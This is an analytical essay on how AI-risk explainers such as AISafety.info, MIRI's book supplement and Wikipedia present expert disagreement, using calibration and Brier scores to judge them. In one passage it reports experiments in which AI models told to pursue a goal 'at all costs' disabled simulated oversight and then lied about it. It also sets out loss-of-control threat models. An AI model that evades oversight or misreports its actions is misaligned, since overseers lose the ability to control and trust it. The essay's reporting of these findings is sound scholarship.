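# How introductory resources on AI risk handle disagreement among experts

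## The disputed claims, the explainers and what calibration means

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can handle a wide variety of tasks) into malicious use, such as fraud and cyberattacks; malfunctions; and systemic effects, such as disruption to jobs. Some of these harms already occur and others are forecast, the gravest being that people will lose control of the systems they build.

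That worry starts from the difficulty of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system on data and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do. Sometimes they reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training. Researchers taught an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

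Most newcomers meet these ideas through an explainer, a curated resource that introduces AI risk, such as an FAQ, a wiki, a panel report, a textbook or a syllabus. Even a short introduction can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people's views before and after an event at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Confidence rose across the audience, including among people whose estimates stayed the same, but greater confidence helps newcomers only if the evidence justifies it. The study covered a single event, and the audience already leaned towards treating AI risk as a priority.

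### Two claims that experts dispute

Two questions divide experts sharply enough to serve as test cases for any explainer.

Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody can easily regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do harm. Some experts think human extinction could follow. Others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

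Many forecasters publish estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, roughly the extinction of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. It is a slight mistake to read these as forecasts of lost control, because such a catastrophe need not involve runaway machines. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the destructive power that superhuman AI would confer, whether people or machines wield it.

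Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work depend on what counts as a match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert forecast was 2050. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses the same term for systems that do better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Two explainers can therefore give different dates for "AGI" without disagreeing about the future.

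### Why informed people disagree

Ignorance of the other side's arguments explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks of reading and debate. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, but even after a long and civil exchange their estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100. The organisers had picked the groups because they disagreed, so the figures are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

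Part of the trouble is that direct evidence is scarce. No catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so researchers have no past cases to count and look for warning signs instead. When they told AI models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence insufficient to determine whether such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control. Timing is similarly hard to judge. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a split over what would follow if AI automated AI research itself. Some people expect the speed-up to transform the economy, and others doubt it.

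People also disagree about how training shapes a system's goals. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals or drives of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The least worried respondents also knew the least about the concepts of AI safety research, and Field concludes that communication should begin with those concepts. But the worry could come first, since people who worry about a danger tend to read about it. The eight-week project also found sceptics who knew the arguments well.

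Finally, people ask for different standards of proof. The sceptics in that project distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Nielsen, who shares the worry, thinks the two sides disagree because they differ in how much it takes to convince them and in how comfortable they are with simplified models. Nielsen compares the dispute to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen adds that the comparison is limited, because scientists can use physics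 to model the climate in detail, but nobody can work out in advance what a system far cleverer than people would do.

### Three choices for every editor

Anyone who writes an explainer has to deal with this dispute somehow, even by leaving it out.

Anyone writing an introduction to AI risk must decide which claims to treat as standard and assert without attribution. They can state as fact that advanced AI might escape human control, report it as the view of some researchers, or give it a probability. Each version leaves a newcomer with a different impression.

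Explainers must also decide how to present dissent. It may appear as an objection with a reply, a separate paragraph, a signed statement or an opposing text. Giving a fringe view too much room creates false balance, where two views seem equally supported even though the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. A real split among experts looks settled when dissent gets too little room.

Explainers must also decide when to revise. Bengio and colleagues published full editions of their report in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates in between, such as the Second Key Update to the International AI Safety Report (2025). Some facts change faster than that. According to the February 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take people about half an hour. In May, using a broadly similar measure, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos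 model could complete tasks that take people just over three hours, with an 80% success rate.

### Calibration and opinion accuracy

To judge these choices one needs a standard for what a newcomer should come away with. Two are useful, and people easily confuse them.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence in a set of claims matches how often such claims prove true. Someone who says "80% sure" about a hundred claims is well calibrated if about eighty turn out to be true. Opinion accuracy is how closely a reader's picture of what experts believe matches the real spread of expert belief. The spread matters as much as the middle, because an average can misrepresent both sides. Averaging the 20% and the 0.12% from the eight-week project, for example, gives about 10%, which is close to neither group's view.

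A reader can do well on one standard and badly on the other. In 2022, a large forecasting tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about future events, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?* A newcomer who learned those figures in 2022 and adopted them as their own would have known what informed people thought, but would have been badly unprepared for what happened. Another newcomer who thought gold likely, and wrongly supposed that the experts agreed, would have made a better forecast despite misunderstanding expert opinion.

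One surprise does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since events with a probability of 8.6% do sometimes happen. But across four benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts gave an average probability of only 24.6% to the results that AI achieved, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. An explainer's writers therefore cannot correct the experts' forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction.

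Forecasters often measure their performance with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if it proves false) and square the result. The score is the average over all the claims:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two readers finish different explainers and judge the same ten claims, six of which later prove true. One reader gives every claim a 90% chance of being true, and the other gives every claim a 60% chance.

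| Stated probability | Six true claims | Four false claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 3.30 ÷ 10 = 0.33 |
| 60% | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 2.40 ÷ 10 = 0.24 |

The confident reader scores slightly better on every true claim but much worse on the four false ones. The 0.09 difference between the two scores is entirely calibration error, which is the squared gap between 90% and the 60% of claims that proved true. Saying 50% throughout, which expresses no knowledge either way, would have scored 0.25, better than the confident reader's score.

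The reader who said 60% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the true claims from the false ones. A third reader might say 80% about five of the claims, four of which prove true, and 40% about the other five, two of which prove true. This reader is just as well calibrated and scores 0.20, because they were more confident in the group with more true claims. Ideally, an explainer would help readers judge both how sure to be overall and which claims deserve more trust.

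### Events that happen once or never

These calculations can't yet be used to judge forecasts of a catastrophic loss of control. Suppose 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04, and one who said 0.12% gets almost exactly zero. The second forecaster scores better, but if the true chance had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of no catastrophe. One outcome therefore can't show which forecast was better, and if a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to score them. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most work are easier to score, since people may live to see it happen, but that is also a single event and may be decades away.

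It is not even clear what a probability of AI catastrophe means. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six if all three unseen sides have stars. Someone guessing from the visible sides would say one in three. All three answers are reasonable, and they differ because much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance about the die. Lohn argues that ignorance also dominates in AI risk, so an expert's "25%" might rest on solid knowledge of the odds or on almost no evidence. He suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The answers would tell a newcomer more than a percentage alone, although Lohn concedes that they would be just as hard to verify.

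In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates to make decisions, though they grant that it may be too late by the time concrete evidence arrives. Defenders of forecasting reply that stated probabilities at least let others track who predicts well.

For now, researchers have to use substitutes such as opinion accuracy, which they can test today by comparing a reader's beliefs about experts with surveys of those experts. Some experimental evidence supports relying on other people's judgement when nobody can observe the truth. In 2021, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching another group's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that forecasters under this scheme were significantly more accurate than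 people who received no score, and about as accurate as those scored against the real answers. Nobody can run that comparison for a catastrophe decades away. A reader with perfect opinion accuracy will also share any mistake the experts have in common.

The other substitute is the shorter-term forecast, which can be scored within a few years but is only weakly linked to the long-term question. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers did not correlate with their views of long-term risk. The eight-week project looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change which side of a dispute a person takes. One of the best cruxes the project found was whether METR or a similar group would detect dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point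 gap between the camps by about one percentage point.

Editors have handled the three choices in five main ways:

- Writers of an argumentative FAQ state the position they hold and reply to the objections against it.
- Encyclopedia editors report published views, and Wikipedia's rule of due weight gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.
- Members of an appointed panel write a consensus report on what they jointly judge the evidence to show, and some panels print a member's dissent under that member's name as a "differing view".
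- Teachers and textbook authors set out competing arguments and let learners compare them.
- Contributors to a mapping wiki break the dispute into separate claims and record the arguments for and against each one.

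## FAQs that argue a case and answer objections

The case for argumentative FAQs is that a newcomer may give the subject only ten minutes, and some arguments about AI risk are better than others. A neutral list of opinions can hide that difference, because it shows readers that people disagree without helping them tell a strong argument from one that was refuted years ago. A writer who has studied the dispute can explain which arguments are stronger and why.

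*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* is based on interviews with 22 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. All of them doubted that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence or thought the movement overstated the danger. The author thought some of them argued well, while others relied on arguments that had already been convincingly refuted in sources they hadn't seen. The interviews suggest that an FAQ could help people who hold an objection only because they never found the reply. It is harder to see how an FAQ helps people whose objections are good, and the author, who judged which objections were good, wanted to promote the case for AI safety.

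### How AISafety.info words its answers

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started an interactive FAQ about existential risk called Stampy, now also known as AISafety.info. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (October 2023), the team announced a trial opening with 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. They wanted one resource to introduce the ideas, answer objections and guide some readers into research. Volunteers built the site, and in two fellowships a small team of paid editors spent three months improving and expanding the text.

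Each answer has an edit button that opens a Google document, where readers can comment and suggest changes for the team to consider. The team asked for feedback on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites whose members often discuss AI risk, and listed factual and logical errors first among the things it wanted to hear about. People there can catch mistakes that a newcomer would miss, but the request was less likely to reach anyone who thinks the whole subject is misguided.

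Readers' comments have improved AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* An early version opened with "Short answer: within your lifetime," which the writers later softened to say that experts think this "likely". As evidence, AISafety.info cited a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which gave a 50% chance by 2047. A reader then pointed out that AI Impacts had asked the question in two ways. The 2047 date was for machines that outperform people at all tasks, while the date for machines that outperform people in all occupations was 2116, beyond the lifetimes of most current readers. The editors added the later date and a combined estimate of 2073. They kept the opening sentence but acknowledged some tension between it and the added dates.

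A median of 2073 means an even chance of arrival by that year. Someone who is 20 in 2026 would then be 67, and someone who is 60 would be 107, so on this survey alone "likely to arrive in your lifetime" is too strong for many readers. Other forecasts in AISafety.info's answer are earlier. In July 2025, for example, the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus was 2033 for "the first general AI system". AISafety.info also warns that the forecasts are speculative and concern different events, and that people who expect AI soon are more likely to study AI safety. These warnings come at the end of a long list, so a newcomer with only a few minutes may not reach them.

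AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports subjective estimates from under 1% to over 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are at the pessimistic end, putting humanity's present chance of survival near zero. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace give 20% and 19%, but according to the footnotes, these figures measure different things. Christiano's is the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, while Grace's includes some outcomes short of extinction.

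An earlier version of AISafety.info's answer explained that any such number is unreliable because nobody has a record of how often civilisations like ours have died out. The later version says only that predicting unprecedented events is hard and that educated guesses are "necessary". Journalists can be blunter, as in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which includes a "reality check" that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds".

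The later version adds more sceptical estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament, where the median expert gave AI-caused extinction a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.4%. A footnote gives reasons to discount these estimates, mainly that the participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. They did, but short-term accuracy in the tournament was unrelated to views of long-term risk, so the mistake is weak evidence against their extinction estimates. The writers give no similar warning about the high estimates.

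They conclude that even the low estimates are "worryingly high", and cite the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4% but still favours major efforts to reduce it. That conclusion is a judgment about how much risk people should accept, so a reader could agree with Garfinkel's estimate but not with his support for major efforts.

AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* reports a median of 30% for the chance of existential disaster from misaligned AI. The figure comes from a survey of researchers who specialise in alignment and existential risk, and people who choose that career are likely to think the danger serious. The page does not mention the tournament's 3%. The questions were not identical, but a newcomer who reads only one of these pages will get a very different idea of what "experts" think depending on which one it is.

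### What happens to the sceptics

The page on expert concern quotes Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several others on the danger. It gives the other side one sentence, saying that leading scientists such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng "have dismissed existential risk from AI". Footnotes link to news stories about their views, but the page omits their reasons and immediately adds that worry is now "a very mainstream position". AISafety.info's *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* calls LeCun a "vocal skeptic", again without giving his reasons. It does quote him on timing, saying he expects human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

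A newcomer who learns only that LeCun disagrees can't weigh his reasons, even though his argument about risk would fit in a sentence. A participant in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an online discussion of a public debate, summarises it as the claim that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous superintelligence without knowing how to control it. LeCun might put it better, and a critic could reply that companies in a race do stupid things.

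The site's writers don't say who holds many of the objections they answer. One such objection is that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products. The writers call this "an extraordinary claim", because companies rarely gain by saying that their products could cause huge harm, and then cite academics who have nothing to sell.

A series that begins with *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* covers deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance and bias. The writers describe each problem, often at length and with sources, and then explain why they focus on something else. On jobs, they fear that a superintelligence able to outcompete people for work might also be able to kill them. On bias, they quote Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea level rise because climate change already causes droughts. They say humanity can address both problems. But they quote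 nobody who thinks bias matters more, so the site's own team wrote both the objection and the answer.

### A chatbot with a chosen library

The site's chatbot grew out of a similar view of objections. *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides about the project, quotes a $5,000 bounty for a program that would take everyone quickly through "the bad alignment bingo", meaning newcomers' usual mistakes. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* describes a forerunner and a plan for it to recommend questions that would guide beginners through the "bad takes bingo". A designer who assumes in advance that a newcomer's objection is an old mistake, as it may well be, will have trouble noticing a good one.

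AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* explains how the prototype worked. The developers collected books, papers and blog posts about alignment, split them into short passages, and converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. New articles arrive automatically from publications the team has selected, and readers can ask the team to add or remove a source.

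The chatbot's prototype always generated an answer first and then suggested human-written ones. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes the later design, which gives users a human-written answer if the site has one and generates an answer only if it does not. The team warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises users to check its sources.

Checking the chatbot's answers against their sources will catch invented claims but not omissions. If a critic's best paper is not in the collection, the chatbot can't retrieve it, so its answers could all be faithful to their sources and still favor one side overall. The team has published the list of sources, so an expert could look for gaps, but a newcomer would not know what was missing.

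### The online answers to a book

Yudkowsky and Soares state their position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement opens with MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* and has a page of common questions for each chapter. Readers can submit more questions. The communications team at MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's own institute, assembled the material.

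The MIRI page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* collects statements by 11 researchers and technology leaders, all of whom signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The page discloses this, but a list of signatories can't show how common the worry is. The page also cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences, in which 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. It doesn't point out that about half did not see a chance that high.

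Small editorial choices also affect what readers learn about expert opinion. MIRI's writers quote Hinton's personal view that the risk is "more than 50 percent". AISafety.info's page about expert concern also reports that he lowers this to between 10% and 20% because other people disagree. Someone who wants to know what Hinton thinks needs both numbers. The two sites also give different figures for what appears to be the same estimate by Christiano of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. MIRI gives 46% in a direct quotation, and AISafety.info gives 55% in a footnote. At least one of these figures seems to be a mistake, and an edit button can help correct it only if someone notices the error.

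The page gives many probabilities, but its writers distrust them. They think a single number for the chance of doom is defeatist, because it does not separate people who believe the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who believe it can but won't. They also think the numbers may be far from reality. Yet they tell readers to treat them as reports of "a genuine emergency", since even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field. AISafety.info argues similarly from Garfinkel's 0.4% estimate. Once a low estimate supports the same conclusion as a high one, the disagreement among experts no longer affects the argument, and readers have less reason to understand why the experts disagree.

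A reviewer at Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and national security, noted the extensive online replies but still judged the book's central thesis unproven. The reviewer thought three questions remained open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, lists critiques and their authors in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of references for a video about the book. The list includes *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, along with pieces by Joe Carlsmith and Will MacAskill, so readers can find the objections in the critics' own words. Not all of these critics think the danger is small. Carlsmith estimates the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking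 AI at above 10%.

### Critics use the same form

People who think existential risk gets too much attention also choose which of their opponents' arguments to answer. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to three habits of thought they associate with longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

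First, they argue, many people treat superintelligence as inevitable, so the public debates how to align it instead of whether to build it. Second, longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and the product outweighs any present harm. That chance comes from experts' personal judgements, so the calculation is much less exact than it looks. Third, the focus on extinction favours harms that are easy to count over values such as dignity and justice, though it seems neutral because everyone agrees that extinction is bad.

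Loi and colleagues name and quote their opponents, and so treat them better than AISafety.info's writers treat LeCun. But they also write all the replies, and some of the people they criticize could answer easily. They quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse as an example of belief in inevitability, for writing that business can go on as usual only if current trends "effectively grind to a halt". MacAskill and Moorhouse are describing what would follow if the trends continued, which leaves open whether they will. Loi and colleagues' argument about future people also doesn't apply to MIRI's case, which depends only on people alive today. For surveys of AI scientists, they cite one from 2017, although AI Impacts had published newer ones.

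Even resources that cite the same report can give different numbers. Loi and colleagues cite the estimate of about 5% from the 2021 draft of Carlsmith's study of power-seeking AI, while AISafety.info's writers cite his final figure of more than 10%.

Still, someone who had read only AISafety.info would learn a good deal from the paper. On the hype objection, Loi and colleagues say that companies can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for harms that already occur, and that a distant catastrophe threatens nobody's profits this year. This argument does not depend on executives lying about extinction, so the FAQ's reply, that they probably believe what they say, does not answer it.

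The two camps also disagree about present harms. AISafety.info's writers say that people can work on bias and extinction together. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but think cooperation fails once one side ranks extinction above everything else. AISafety.info's writers do give the dangers of superintelligence "the greatest importance" in their series on "real concerns". So the dispute is as much about money and attention as about probability, which a newcomer would not see clearly from either text alone.

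### Can readers allow for a slant they know about?

In all these resources, the same side picks the objections and answers them. Defenders of the format can reply that every explainer involves selection, since somebody has to decide which experts to list, in what order and at what length, even if the result looks neutral. Readers who know that a writer is arguing a case can allow for it, which they can't do if they mistake a slanted summary for a neutral one.

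This reply works best where the advocacy is obvious, as it is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in AlgorithmWatch's text, which is labeled a position paper. It is less obvious on AISafety.info, which a newcomer could easily take for an encyclopedia. The site's team says openly that it concentrates on existential risk, but it also hopes to become "the go-to reference" for reliable information. At the foot of the site's pages, the team says it wants AI's effects to be "beneficial rather than catastrophic", a goal hardly anyone would oppose.

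A reader who notices the slant still knows only its direction. Someone who decides to lower the 30% median on the page about expert concern might settle on 20% or 3%, and nothing on that page would help them choose. They also can't work out LeCun's argument just from knowing that the site's writers reject it. Openness about advocacy helps most when the writers also link to the other side's own words, as 80,000 Hours does, and adding those links takes little work.

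### Persuasion is not calibration

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines survey respondents' reasons for rejecting the Statement on AI Risk. The researchers suggest that comparing AI with other major threats might provoke a backlash among people who care strongly about those threats or find the comparison hard to believe, though they caution that their data do not clearly show this. Such a backlash would matter for FAQs because MIRI and AISafety.info both quote the statement prominently.

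Writers can learn from such research what puts readers off, but not whether those who keep reading end up with more accurate beliefs. When AISafety.info announced its chatbot, one commenter hoped that a future version could "convince everyone" that AI safety is a big deal. A chatbot that persuasive would work just as well for someone promoting a mistaken view.

Researchers can use the Brier score, on which lower is better, to check whether an FAQ that persuades readers also makes them more accurate. Suppose a reader knows nothing about ten claims and gives each a 50% chance of being true, for a score of 0.25. An FAQ then persuades them to raise every estimate to 80%. If eight of the claims prove true, their score improves to 0.16, but if only five do, it worsens to 0.34. A study that measured only how far the reader's opinion had moved would get the same result in both cases. To tell the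 cases apart, researchers would have to score readers on claims whose truth they can check.

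## Encyclopedias that report published views in proportion

Wikipedia's volunteer editors can describe the dispute over AI risk, but they must not take a side in it, and they must base what they write on reliable published sources. Unlike people writing an argumentative FAQ, they may not choose objections and write replies on their own authority.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy originally called for text that both supporters and opponents of an idea could agree to, with the caveat that some ideologues would never be satisfied. The current rules are much more detailed, and editors can't override them by consensus.

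### How the rules work

An editor who wants to add the claim that advanced AI might escape human control must first decide whether to word it as fact or opinion. If reliable sources do not dispute the claim, the editor states it plainly, since a needless "according to" makes a settled matter look doubtful. If reliable sources contradict each other, the editor must treat the claim as an opinion and name the people who hold it. Editors should avoid phrases such as "many people think", which do not specify who or how many. "Most people think" is acceptable only if a published survey supports it.

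Next the editor decides how much room to give the claim. Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, this depends on how prominent the claim is in reliable published sources, not on what the public or Wikipedia's editors believe. The rule covers more than word count, since an editor can also favour a view by placing it first or choosing a flattering picture. Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, offered a rough test in 2003. Editors should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in the main article, even if it is true and the editor can prove it.

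So the rule is meant to represent published opinion accurately. It helps calibration only to the extent that the published majority is right, and the forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad show that informed opinion can be very wrong.

Due weight also guards against false balance, which psychologists have studied mainly in coverage of subjects such as climate change. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, thinks this part of the policy betrays the original one. He argues that editors who speak of false balance are picking winners and losers regardless of how common each view is in the general population. But public opinion is an odd measure to use for a technical question. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of American adults feared that AI could threaten civilisation, so counting the public would give the worried side more room whatever specialists thought. Sanger's complaint is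 stronger where experts are split. In those cases, the policy tells editors to describe both sides and to rely on sources that describe the disagreement without taking part in it. Such sources are hard to find on AI risk.

Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from publishing new ideas or joining two published facts to reach a conclusion that neither source reaches. The policy's example is a sentence that gives the United Nations' goal of world peace and then mentions 160 wars since its founding. Both halves may be true, but together they imply that the UN has failed. Changing "160 wars" to "only 160 wars" implies the opposite. Editors may do simple arithmetic, but they should not compare statistics from sources that used different methods.

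This restricts what editors can write about a subject like AI risk. An editor who notices that two forecasts of "AGI" concern different events can't draw a conclusion from the mismatch unless a reliable source already has. An editor also can't add a reply to Yann LeCun, however good, unless somebody has already published it.

The remaining rules concern editors. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline says that people with a close tie to a subject should disclose it and propose changes on the article's talk page, where editors discuss the text, instead of editing the article directly. Having a conflict of interest describes a person's situation and does not imply bias. Experts are welcome to write about their own field and may cite their own work within reason. The guideline also warns campaigners that what insiders regard as "getting the word out" can look like propaganda to everyone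 else. Many alignment researchers are both experts and, in a mild way, campaigners, since they think the public ought to know about the danger.

The case for these rules is that they let people who disagree about AI write one article together. Contributors have to agree on what reliable sources say about the likelihood of a loss of control, not on how likely it is. That is an easier question, and a sceptic and a worried researcher can check the answer by reading the same sources. A critic who thinks the article is unfair can also edit it, whereas a critic of AISafety.info can only send its team a suggestion.

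### Researchers rewrite the article on alignment

In August 2020 a Wikipedia editor called SoerenMind proposed a new article on AI alignment, in a discussion now on *Talk:AI alignment*. SoerenMind disclosed an affiliation with a machine learning group at Oxford and experience in four AI safety labs, and asked whether the existing editors supported the plan. They broadly did. One pointed out that studying a topic professionally is not in itself a conflict of interest. Another warned that conference papers and preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, might not be good enough sources. SoerenMind shared a draft of two rewritten sections in January 2021. One editor skimmed it and thought it looked okay, and SoerenMind added the sections to an existing article in February. A second editor approved them the next day.

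That same day another editor complained that the number of preprints made the article seem "puffed-up". SoerenMind removed many of them, along with the claims that depended on them, and defended the rest. SoerenMind argued that some of the field's most respected papers exist only as preprints, and that the remaining ones came from leading researchers at groups such as OpenAI and DeepMind and had support from secondary sources. The defence is reasonable, but it makes a paper's inclusion depend on its researchers' standing within AI safety, which someone who doubts the whole field might not accept.

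Later that month the editor Rolf H Nelson asked for other opinions on the removal of sceptical material. Nelson, who had possibly written the material, wanted to keep it as a record of "widely-held and influential schools of thought". SoerenMind replied that the new text covered the idea of an off switch elsewhere, and offered to restore anything important. Nobody else joined the thread until 2023, when a reader pointed out that Gary Marcus, whom the article listed as a sceptic, had called for machines with "consensus human values".

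SoerenMind disclosed, consulted and compromised, largely following the guideline, but too few outsiders checked the article. Editors can't give something due weight until someone notices that the article leaves it out, and on this page one editor did most of that checking.

A second rewrite began in June 2022. The contributors included several alignment researchers, two of them from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. When the team announced the result to others in the field, it reported about 20,000 readers in a month and said that Wikipedia was more credible than blog posts. One commenter suggested putting links to other alignment resources in the citations, because citations tend to survive later edits. This is a practical way of getting the word out, and it shows why the guideline mentions doing so.

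The team also noted that most Wikipedia readers spend less than a minute on the page, so the introduction matters most. Its late 2026 version says that many prominent researchers and company leaders think AI is approaching human-like abilities and could endanger civilisation if misaligned. It names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and mentions the heads of three leading AI companies. Its only mention of the opposing view is the sentence "These risks remain debated."

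Further down, editors list 16 computer scientists who have pointed out the risk, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, who both died more than 60 years ago. They then list four sceptics, still including Marcus, alongside François Chollet, LeCun and Oren Etzioni. One sentence covers all their views, which are that AGI is far off, that it would not seek power or would fail to get it, or that alignment will not be hard. A newcomer can't tell who holds which view.

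The article's editors attribute some claims about loss of control but not others. They properly attribute the gravest claim, writing that researchers "argue" that misaligned systems could disempower humanity. But they also write that future systems capable of long-term planning "are expected to develop unwanted power-seeking strategies", without saying who expects this. Many of the experts in Field's survey who see AI as a controllable tool would not expect it. On timing, the editors write that some leading researchers expect AGI this decade, some expect it much later, and many think both are possible. This is accurate but gives readers very little help in judging when AGI might arrive.

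### Two neighbouring articles

In July 2023 the separate article on AI safety received a conflict-of-interest tag over links to the Center for AI Safety. Such a tag is a request for other editors to check for slant and does not establish that there is any. In late 2026 the article still divided the field into robustness, monitoring and alignment, citing a paper led by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, and work by DeepMind's safety team. Researchers in the field may divide it this way themselves, though a historian or a critic might have divided it differently.

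This encyclopedia article lists losing control of future AGI among the "speculative risks", next to permanent dictatorships. Its introduction presents Andrew Ng as the sceptic, citing his 2015 comparison of such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, and then the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who urges caution. Ng's line is memorable, but it is more than ten years old and conveys his attitude without much of his reasoning. The introduction also gives a survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and leaves readers to weigh it against Ng's comparison.

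The rules can leave an article short of criticism even when its editors want more. In a 2016 dispute on the talk page of the article on existential risk from AI, editors removed criticisms because they were unsourced or amounted to original research, while agreeing that the article needed more criticism. Both judgements can be right, but an editor can delete a badly sourced paragraph in seconds, while finding a well-sourced replacement may take an afternoon, and the rules don't oblige anyone to do it.

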